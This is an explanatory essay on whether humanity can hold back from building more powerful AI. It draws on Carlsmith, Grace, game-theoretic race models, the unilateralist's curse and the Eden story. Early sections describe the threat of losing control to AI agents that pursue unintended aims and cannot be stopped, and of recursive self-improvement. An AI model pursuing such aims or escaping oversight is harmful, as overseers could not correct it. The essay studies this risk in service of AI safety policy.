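# Can humanity refrain from building more powerful AI when restraint is the safer option?

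## What it means to refrain, and why the question is asked of AI

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping work on more powerful artificial intelligence to keep it safe. The term comes from a series of essays on building advanced AI by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Carlsmith treats safety as depending on restraint, progress in making AI models safe, and skill at judging how dangerous a given model is.

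The worry behind the term goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts its discussion of today's debate from that passage. Good's machine is now called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The loop that might produce it, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement.

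People fear losing control of AI, which means ending up with AI agents that pursue aims nobody intended and that nobody can stop. Carlsmith argues that this risk is a reason for restraint, because finding out how to keep a model under control takes time. Developers who build each generation before they know how to control it may eventually build one that they can't, and if that one is capable enough, humanity won't get a second try. AI models can do much of the safety research, but that also takes time.

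By late 2026 AI was helping to build better AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though people still chose which problems to work on. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study conducted inside the company. It found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, but Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts AI's share at less than half after allowing for growth in research computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of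 the evidence the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, as Martin noted in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

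### If restraint is safer

None of this proves that holding back would be safer. The question is whether the people who could hold back will do so if it is safer for everyone to hold back.

Some people doubt that AI is dangerous enough to call for restraint. Salvaggio regards the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement as speculative, and sets METR's figures beside the fact that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Others accept the danger but think restraint would make it worse, for instance by handing the lead to less careful developers. The question is still worth asking. Before anyone knows how much harm a patient's drinking does, a doctor can ask whether the patient would manage to give it up. Carlsmith similarly asks sceptics what they would think of restraint if they came to believe in the danger, and what it would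 take to convince them. Even someone who thinks the danger is low has a reason to care about the answer, since it is better to find out that nobody can stop before stopping becomes necessary.

Whether restraint is the safer option also depends on what is lost by waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Carlsmith uses 0.1% for the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ruins civilisation. If a safe superintelligence would end both kinds of loss, a year's delay is worth it, very roughly, when it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points for someone who counts only the people now alive, or by more than 0.1 points for someone who counts only the survival of civilisation. The case for delay therefore depends much more on how fast the risk falls than on how high it starts.

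The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of present people and concludes that even ideal restraint is generally worth maintaining for a few years at most. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and concludes that it is worth maintaining for at least a few years, perhaps much longer. So the claim that restraint is safer is always about a certain amount of restraint at a certain time, and a person can accept it for three years but reject it for thirty.

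### How much restraint

Many people who want AI development to slow down don't want it to stop. In 2026 the word for slowing down was "pacing". Amodei used it to mean that companies take long enough to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, and he was explicit that it doesn't mean halting the training of models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Martin traces the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so the most anyone can do is slow it down.

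A stricter policy is to keep developing AI up to a danger threshold, then stop until there is good evidence that the next step is safe. Carlsmith favours something like this, with standards that apply again at each new level of capability and a workable way to meet them. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single long pause in which researchers solve the problem permanently. He is also wary of requiring something like a formal proof of safety before work resumes, because the downsides of waiting keep adding up.

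Halting a whole category of work goes further, since nobody has to wait for a particular model to look dangerous. A moratorium is an agreed halt of this kind that lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. A society can also give up a technology permanently. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants humanity to forgo AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith suspects that people would lose more by this than Aguirre hopes.

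These degrees leave out one kind of restraint, which is moving effort from risky work to other work. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) includes this in what slowing down can cover. It also includes a general loss of speed, such as a fall in funding would cause, and halting categories of work until people can be confident that they are safe, which could mean forever for an intrinsically unsafe system. Moving effort is easy to miss because the total amount of research may not shrink. A laboratory that moves half its staff from training larger models to studying existing ones is practising restraint, even though its payroll is unchanged.

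Grace also disputes that this would be a radical departure. She argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, sometimes far too much of it. One of her examples is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that restraint is possible even when it means giving up a great deal, and that people can restrain the wrong thing.

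### Alone or together

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one company or state practises whatever the others do, from collective restraint, which involves several actors at once through agreement, law or enforcement. Carlsmith also describes two ways to practise individual restraint.

He calls one of them "burning a lead", which means that a developer ahead of its rivals uses the gap to work on safety. If it is nine months ahead, it can spend up to nine months making its current model safe without falling behind the next-best developer. But it must first gain that lead, and if every company races to get one, none of them may end up far ahead.

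The other is "dropping out of the race", which means slowing or stopping even if that means falling behind. A developer might do this because it thinks the risk of continuing is too high, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It might also hope to take a little pressure off its rivals, or want to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It can keep publishing safety research, and could do more of it. But the developers that stay in the race still pose the danger. Anthropic makes the same point about a pause by a single laboratory, which it says could start tomorrow but would mainly change who is in front.

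That is the argument for acting together. Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, because a government can bind all of its companies at once. States already demand detailed safety cases from nuclear power stations and airlines, and he thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company whose mistake could kill everyone. No comparable authority exists over countries, and he doubts that the world should want one, given what a world government could do with its power. That leaves tools such as treaties, inspections and export controls.

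### Five ways to fail

Restraint takes no effort when everyone can see that a thing is bad for them. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. An AI system that would probably destroy the world, including its makers, is about as useless to them as sand is as food, and she sees no deep economic force that would compel anyone to build it. If people build it anyway, something has gone wrong, and there are at least five possible causes.

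One is *disbelief*, where the actor doesn't think the danger is real. Disbelief makes a deal especially hard to arrange. As Carlsmith observes, an actor who sees no danger may press on whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everybody slows down, since that actor sees only drawbacks in it.

An actor may also believe in the danger and be willing to stop if the others did, but expect them to go ahead. This is *distrust*. Similarly, a depositor may withdraw her savings from a sound bank because everyone else seems to be withdrawing theirs. With AI, the fear is of a defector, who keeps building while others hold back. Martin says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Whether it is then sensible to go ahead depends on the payoffs, but Carlsmith warns that the expectation can fulfil itself. Two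 rivals who each assume the other will defect will both defect as a result.

In cases of *private gain*, the builder keeps the profit and other people bear most of the risk. For example, a factory saves money by dumping its waste into a river that other people drink from. Assurances about rivals wouldn't help, because the owner would keep dumping even if every other factory stopped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the danger in a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' money, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Human extinction would kill the shareholders too, but their own lives are a tiny part of what is at stake, and the money arrives first. The gain also needn't be money, since Grace mentions people who care a great deal about a chance at scientific success. Outsiders can't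 easily tell private gain from distrust, because a company that wants the profit can always say it is worried about its competitors.

An actor may also fail to refrain out of *desire*, because it wants the thing itself too much to leave it alone. Someone on a diet may eat cake while alone in the kitchen. This can happen without a rival, and the desire may be generous. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Grace adds that working out how minds work well enough to make new ones is deeply interesting, and it can be hard to feel that one shouldn't take part. People who expect advanced AI to bring very long lives may also dread dying just before it arrives, even if their descendants would still benefit.

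The remaining way to fail is a *failed agreement*, in which the parties agree to stop but then can't check on one another or can't keep it up. Such checking, called verification, is hard for AI. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. The company expects it would slow down or pause for a time if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the systems for verifying this don't yet exist.

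Keeping an agreement going is a separate difficulty. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because new governments may pull out and more actors may become able to build dangerous AI over time. If negotiators can foresee that an agreement won't hold, they have little reason to draw it up.

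## How rivals can each build what all would rather leave unbuilt

People who oppose slowing down often argue that if they don't build powerful AI, somebody worse will. If every rival reasons this way, they all build something that each would rather nobody built. This is a collective-action problem, in which actors choosing separately reach a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. Some collective-action problems are much easier to escape than others, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who make the "somebody worse" argument assume they face one of the hard ones.

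### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one. Trust wouldn't help, because a suspect who was certain of the other's silence would still do better to confess. They need something that changes the consequences, such as a gang that punishes informers.

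In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag should wait too. A hunter who expects the other to chase a hare should do the same, since waiting alone would leave him with nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter could gain by changing course alone. The hunters lack only trust that the other will wait, so reassurance may be enough to get them to cooperate.

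### A worked example

Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, and gives an example with two countries, A and B. A believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if A builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the world that follows is somewhere between one run by A and one run by B.

To turn this into a full game, one has to put values on the outcomes, and the values here are only for illustration. Suppose A values its own victory at 1, a shared order at 0.65, B's victory at 0.3 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. A's expected payoffs are then:

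| | B restrains | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.585 | 0.12 |
| **A rushes** | 0.50 | 0.31 |

If both restrain, for example, there is a 90% chance of survival and a shared order worth 0.65, which gives 0.585. If both rush, A gets 0.31, the average of 0.50 and 0.12. B faces the same table if it thinks its own AI would be the less dangerous one. They can't both be right, but each can sincerely believe it.

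This is a stag hunt, in which A does better to match B's choice, whether B restrains or rushes. A's decision should therefore depend on the probability p that it assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 0.585p + 0.12(1 − p) to A, and rushing is worth 0.50p + 0.31(1 − p), so A does better to restrain only when p is above about 69%. The threshold is high because A gains only 0.085 by restraining when B also restrains, but loses 0.19 by restraining when B rushes.

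So A will rush even if it thinks there is, say, a 60% chance that B will hold back. B reasons the same way and rushes too. The expectation of defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and each country seems to have been right not to trust the other. Carlsmith adds that joint restraint is more likely when countries credibly signal that they are willing to hold back.

### What changes the game

The result depends on the numbers. Suppose A considers a world run by B no better than extinction, so it values B's victory at 0 and a shared order at 0.5. Joint restraint is now worth 0.45 to A, but rushing alone is still worth 0.50. If both rush, A gets 0.25, and if only B rushes, A gets 0. A now does better to rush whatever B does, though it would still prefer joint restraint to a race. If B feels the same way about A, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each will rush even if assured that the other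 will hold back.

When the rivals are less hostile, A can hold back with less confidence that B will too. If A values B's victory at 0.6 and a shared order at 0.8, it needs to be only 37% sure of B's restraint.

Beliefs about risk matter just as much. With the original values, if A estimates the risk from its own AI at below about 41% instead of 50%, rushing alone looks better to A than joint restraint. A country that is slightly too confident in its own engineers can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Such overconfidence is plausible because the engineers who estimate the risk are often the ones who want to build.

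It also matters whether a second project adds to the danger. In the table, only the winner's AI can cause extinction. Carlsmith points out that if both countries build, either one's failure might cause it. If the failures were independent, the chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and A's payoff when both rush would drop from 0.31 to 0.13, barely above the 0.12 it gets by standing aside. A would then need only about an 11% chance that B would hold back to make holding back its own better choice. If two projects were even more dangerous than that, restraint would be A's best choice whatever B did.

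The game the countries are playing depends on their beliefs and values, and none of these changes to it involves more computing power or a new treaty. Two rivals competing for a prize are therefore not always in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Is AI an arms race?

Grace makes a similar case by starting from an arms race and changing it. In the arms race, each side gives up one unit to build weapons, and a side with more weapons than the other takes ten units from it. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and end up one unit poorer. She then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses all ten units they have. In this version, which she calls a "suicide race", nobody has a reason to build, even if a rival does.

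Most people's views of AI lie between the two. Suppose building brings a 50% chance of doom and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. Building alone then has an expected payoff of −1, and the payoff is 0 if nobody builds. If the other side builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10, so each side does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, the game remains an arms race while the chance of doom is below 45%, and building is never the better choice once the chance is above 90%.

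Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of research. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45% would fall to about 8%, so someone who thinks AI is fairly safe but cares a great deal about survival may still be in a stag hunt. The 90% would stay the same, because once the rival is building, the danger exists whether or not one joins in. Caring more about survival therefore gives a side more reason to join in mutual restraint, but no more reason to restrain alone.

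Restraint by one side can still make sense if it makes the rival safer. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed. She gives AI a 7% chance of causing doom and supposes that the rival puts no effort into safety and is more likely to use a victory badly. These assumptions seem to favor racing, but she also assumes that half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The best strategy is then to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because the rival's AI will be halfway to full safety. The conclusion depends heavily on that share, which would be much lower if the rival ignored the research or couldn't get it.

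In Time in 2023, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, a little more carefully than Bob would. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, which one side can win, the winner here may be the AI itself.

Some writers on international politics have reached similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for the United States to race to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, and a state that puts survival first should want neither. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing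 to AGI* (2025), accept that the case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but reject the payoffs it assumes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They think that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so only the fear of coming second affects a side's decision whether to wait. This reasoning holds when the danger is the same whatever a side does, but not in Carlsmith's example, where joint restraint cuts the risk from at least 50% to 10%.

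Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the boundaries. Each of two states either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but winning that way carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe −C, where C is how bad the state thinks it would be.

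When two such states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give three ranges of C. Below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is then a less reliable way to win. If one state is well ahead, the formulas also give a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

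In the model, a government that thought extinction ten times as bad as victory was good would pause on its own, but only because a state that pauses can still win. Against an evenly matched racer, it wins safely about 18% of the time. If a country that really stopped had no chance of winning, the risk would be 15% whether it raced or not, and no value of C would make it pause against a racer. This makes the result less robust than the stag hunt in the middle range.

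Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, polls and government summits since 2023. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence is mostly what people have said and the institutions they have set up, and a government can say a lot and set up many institutions without giving up any AI.

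### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

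A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at the equilibrium, s = µ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with µ, because a larger µ makes skill matter more in the race relative to cutting corners.

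Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

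Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge can't respond in either way. The other patterns have exceptions. For instance, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

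A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the worry that more rivals make the race more dangerous. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, effort shifts towards speed and the chance of doom once AGI arrives goes up. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers can improve matters in some conditions in the model, but they also add to the worry that a few companies will have too much power.

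### Rivals who can watch each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions once. Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it, which changes the effect of information.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and each step adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Either firm can stop, but it can't start again.

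If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. Both stop by the point where pulling ahead of a stopped rival is no longer worth the risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competition may still take them further than a monopolist would go, but not to certain disaster.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. If each firm has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, both race forever in every equilibrium. At middling levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection can do harm at this level, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop can wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping immediately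 becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low compared with the profits from progress, firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria.

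One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. Relative to their initial profits, two firms that start level earn 0.40 each if both pace and about 0.345 each if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns only 0.340, so it would rather race. Neither firm can get the higher earnings from pacing unless the other slows down too.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. A risk too small to worry a shareholder might be far too large for everybody else, and in that case the firms would race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race by itself.

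Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can see only the models their rivals have released, a firm that cheats can race in private for months and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, firms then keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest, because the information is different. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, but learning that the rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. An evaluator who reported both might do some harm as well as good, so it would be better to report whether a company is keeping to a limit than to report its exact progress.

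### One optimist is enough

The actors discussed so far want to win, but a dangerous technology can get built even if nobody cares who builds it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each do something that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each decides from an independent estimate of whether the act would help.

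Suppose the act would be harmful, and each of five actors independently has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the power of five, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty actors, that chance rises to 99%. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The group's average opinion may be quite accurate, but whether the act happens depends on its most optimistic member.

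In the mid-1800s, for example, many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Such people could share their evidence, allow for the likelihood that whoever is most eager to act has overestimated the benefits, or take a vote. If the five actors above decided by majority vote, the chance of a harmful decision would fall from 67% to about 6%.

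A vote among those able to act may still be biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be a bad idea. This applies strongly to AI, since researchers who think nobody should build superintelligence are unlikely to have spent ten years and billions of dollars learning how. A poll of leading AI companies would therefore leave many of them out.

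The curse also affects agreements. A single optimist about the technology can create the danger, and if a treaty to prevent it needs every country's consent, a single country that underestimates the treaty's value can block it.

The 67% figure holds only if the actors' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for AI companies. They read the same papers and hire from one another, so they may all be right or all wrong. This makes it less likely that only one of them will be wrong, but it also makes a majority vote less useful.

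*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects more broadly, defending people who act without everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little more defiance did them good. The objection is a fair reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for superintelligence, where a mistake might leave nobody to correct it.

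### Countries and companies are not single players

All these models wrongly treat a country or a company as if it had one mind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state's policy results from many smaller games inside it. An American governing party has to think about an election within four years, and what helps it win may be bad for the country. Grace adds in her Time article that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but enormously to the researchers and investors involved. A country's citizens might be in a stag hunt while its decision-makers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

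People also don't always follow the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points than safe development in every round, but it also adds to the risk of losing everything. Over a full race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, which comes to less than 59 once the risk exceeds about 13%. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. If real companies behave this way, the company that is behind may be the hardest to persuade to slow down.

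Carlsmith argues that all this can make the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks the chance of extinction is 5% whatever anybody does. With the values in the original table, joint restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.65 to A, or about 0.62, and a race that each side is equally likely to win is worth the same. If waiting has any downside for A, it prefers the race. A will rush even if it is certain that B will restrain, so this is not a stag hunt. It is not a prisoner's dilemma either, because A doesn't prefer joint restraint to a race.

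If B knows that A will rush, its best choice in the original table is to rush too, even if it sees the danger, because rushing gives it 0.31 instead of 0.12. One sceptic can therefore start a race even when everyone else takes the risk seriously.

Divisions within countries can also help. Grace thinks that talk of "us" and "them" hides many possible moves. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China would ignore them, China is well placed to propose them. She also notes that countries with quite different cultures have adopted similar limits on some risky technologies, often without an agreement, because scientists and the public in each place had similar worries. Good evidence about the risk might persuade a sceptic in country A when an assurance about country B would not, and it could reach A's scientists and voters even if their government didn't want to hear it.

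## Eden: a prohibition broken without any rival

In most of the models above, people build a dangerous thing partly because someone else might build it first. In the story of the Garden of Eden (Genesis 2–3), restraint fails without any such competitor. Readers have argued for some two thousand years about why the first two humans did the one thing God had told them not to do. A story can't show how often people fail in this way, but it can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a real race.

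### What happens in the garden

In the translation of *Genesis* published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, God plants a garden full of trees that are beautiful and good for food, and puts a man there to look after it. The man may eat from any tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and if he eats from that one, he will die. God gives no reason for the rule. The garden also contains a tree of life, which the rule doesn't mention.

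God gives this order before making the woman, and in chapter 3 she tells the serpent a stricter version, that they mustn't eat the fruit "or even touch it". Rashi, a medieval Jewish commentator, passes on a tradition in which the serpent pushes her against the tree and points out that she is still alive. People who catch one exaggeration in a warning may stop believing the rest of it.

In Genesis itself, the serpent tells Eve that she won't die. It says God knows the fruit will make the couple like gods, who know good and evil, which hints that God had a selfish motive for the warning. Much of what it predicts comes true. The couple gain knowledge, God remarks that the man has become "like one of us", and nobody dies that day. In the USCCB's notes, the penalty is that humans became mortal. When a penalty is slow to arrive, people who said it wouldn't come seem right for a while.

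The woman sees that the tree is good for food, pleasing to look at and desirable for gaining wisdom. The other trees already offered food and beauty, so this one adds only wisdom. She no longer considers the threat of death. She eats, then gives some to her husband, who is with her, and he eats too.

Eve's failure combines disbelief with desire, but Adam's is harder to classify. Augustine, a North African bishop of the early 400s, writes in Book XIV of *The City of God* that Eve believed the serpent but Adam didn't, and that Adam ate because he couldn't bear to be parted from his only companion. Similarly, someone might join a project because their friends work there, even though they think it's dangerous.

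Neither Adam nor Eve is racing the other. Eve doesn't hurry to eat before Adam can, and she shares the fruit with him. They would lose nothing by waiting, even if wanting to be like gods counts as competing with God. They also can't say that somebody worse would have eaten it. Similarly, a treaty or a single worldwide project might remove the rivalry in AI, but the people in charge could still build something too dangerous because they didn't believe the warnings or wanted it too much.

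When God asks what happened, the man blames the woman, whom he says God put there, and the woman blames the snake. Both are telling the truth about who persuaded them, but Augustine considers the excuses worse than the original offence, because neither persuader had a better claim to obedience than God. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, is more lenient in *Against Heresies* (Book III, Chapter 23). He takes Adam's hiding as a sign of shame, and his choice of scratchy fig leaves as a sign of repentance. An AI company that blames its competitors may also be describing them accurately, but unlike Adam and Eve, it has its excuse ready before it acts.

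### A rule, then a guard

God now considers that the man might also eat from the tree of life and live forever. God expels the couple instead of giving a second command, and stations cherubim, or heavenly guardians, with a fiery revolving sword to block the way to the tree.

A prohibition leaves an act possible and relies on people to choose not to do it. Denying access makes the act impossible, or at least very difficult. A parent can tell a child not to eat the biscuits, or can put them on a shelf that the child can't reach. The rule depends on the child resisting every time they are tempted, but the shelf works even if they think the rule is silly. However, somebody has to be strong enough to put up a barrier and maintain it.

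In Book IV of *Against Heresies*, Irenaeus writes that God made humans free and gives them good advice without coercing them. This could explain why God didn't guard the first tree. A guard would have prevented the eating, but it would also have left the couple no chance to obey. Augustine sets a higher standard, since he thinks that wanting the fruit and leaving it alone only from fear of punishment would already have been a sin. A company that stops building dangerous AI only because it fears a fine would fail Augustine's test, but everyone would be just as safe as if it had stopped for a better reason.

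Readers also disagree about why God closed off the tree of life. Irenaeus says God acted out of pity, because an immortal sinner would go on sinning forever, and rejects the suggestion that God was envious. In *To Autolycus*, Theophilus, a bishop of Antioch at about the same time, also calls the expulsion a kindness, a period of discipline before God restores humanity. Anyone who denies others access to powerful AI is likely to face the same suspicion, and may sometimes deserve it, since a government could present its own monopoly as a safety measure.

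The guard also comes too late to undo the first failure. God can keep the couple from the tree of life, but they leave the garden with the knowledge they gained. Objects are easier to guard than ideas, which is one reason proposals for denying access to dangerous AI often focus on computing hardware.

### Would it have been better to refrain?

The answer depends partly on what the knowledge of good and evil was. According to the USCCB's notes, it may mean either moral autonomy, in which humans decide for themselves what is good, or a broader knowledge of what helps and harms people, like the knowledge that comes with adulthood. Eating the fruit looks like a revolt under the first interpretation and more like growing up under the second.

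Augustine has no doubt that refraining would have been better. The couple and their descendants would have lived happily, without illness or death, until God raised them to the still greater happiness of the angels. He accepts that God draws good from human sin, but adds that good can exist without evil. He thinks the fruit itself was harmless, since God wouldn't have planted anything bad in such a place. The wrong was in disobeying, and it was worse because the command was so easy to keep, as the couple had plenty of other food and no unruly appetite to fight.

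Augustine attributes Adam and Eve's disobedience to pride, which he defines as a craving for undue exaltation. He argues that the promise of becoming like gods wouldn't have attracted them if they hadn't already begun to live for themselves. But this doesn't explain why two contented people became proud. Augustine replies that they could fall away from God because God had made them out of nothing, which explains how the fall was possible but not why it happened. If he is right, though, restraint can fail even when it is easy and requires little sacrifice.

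Theophilus thinks the knowledge was good but Adam was too young for it. He compares Adam to a baby, who needs milk before it can eat bread. God wanted Adam to stay innocent "for some time longer", so on this reading the prohibition was a moratorium. Irenaeus gives a similar account of human growth in *Against Heresies* (Book IV, Chapter 38), but he is explaining why God didn't make people perfect from the start and doesn't discuss Adam eating the fruit. He argues that newly created humans couldn't have received perfection, and that it is irrational for them to want to be gods before they have become fully human.

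This reading is closest to the view that humanity should build superintelligence eventually but isn't ready yet. It also exposes a difficulty with that view, because Adam had a parent who could decide when he was old enough, whereas humanity would have to judge its own readiness. The people most eager to build superintelligence would have a reason to overestimate that readiness.

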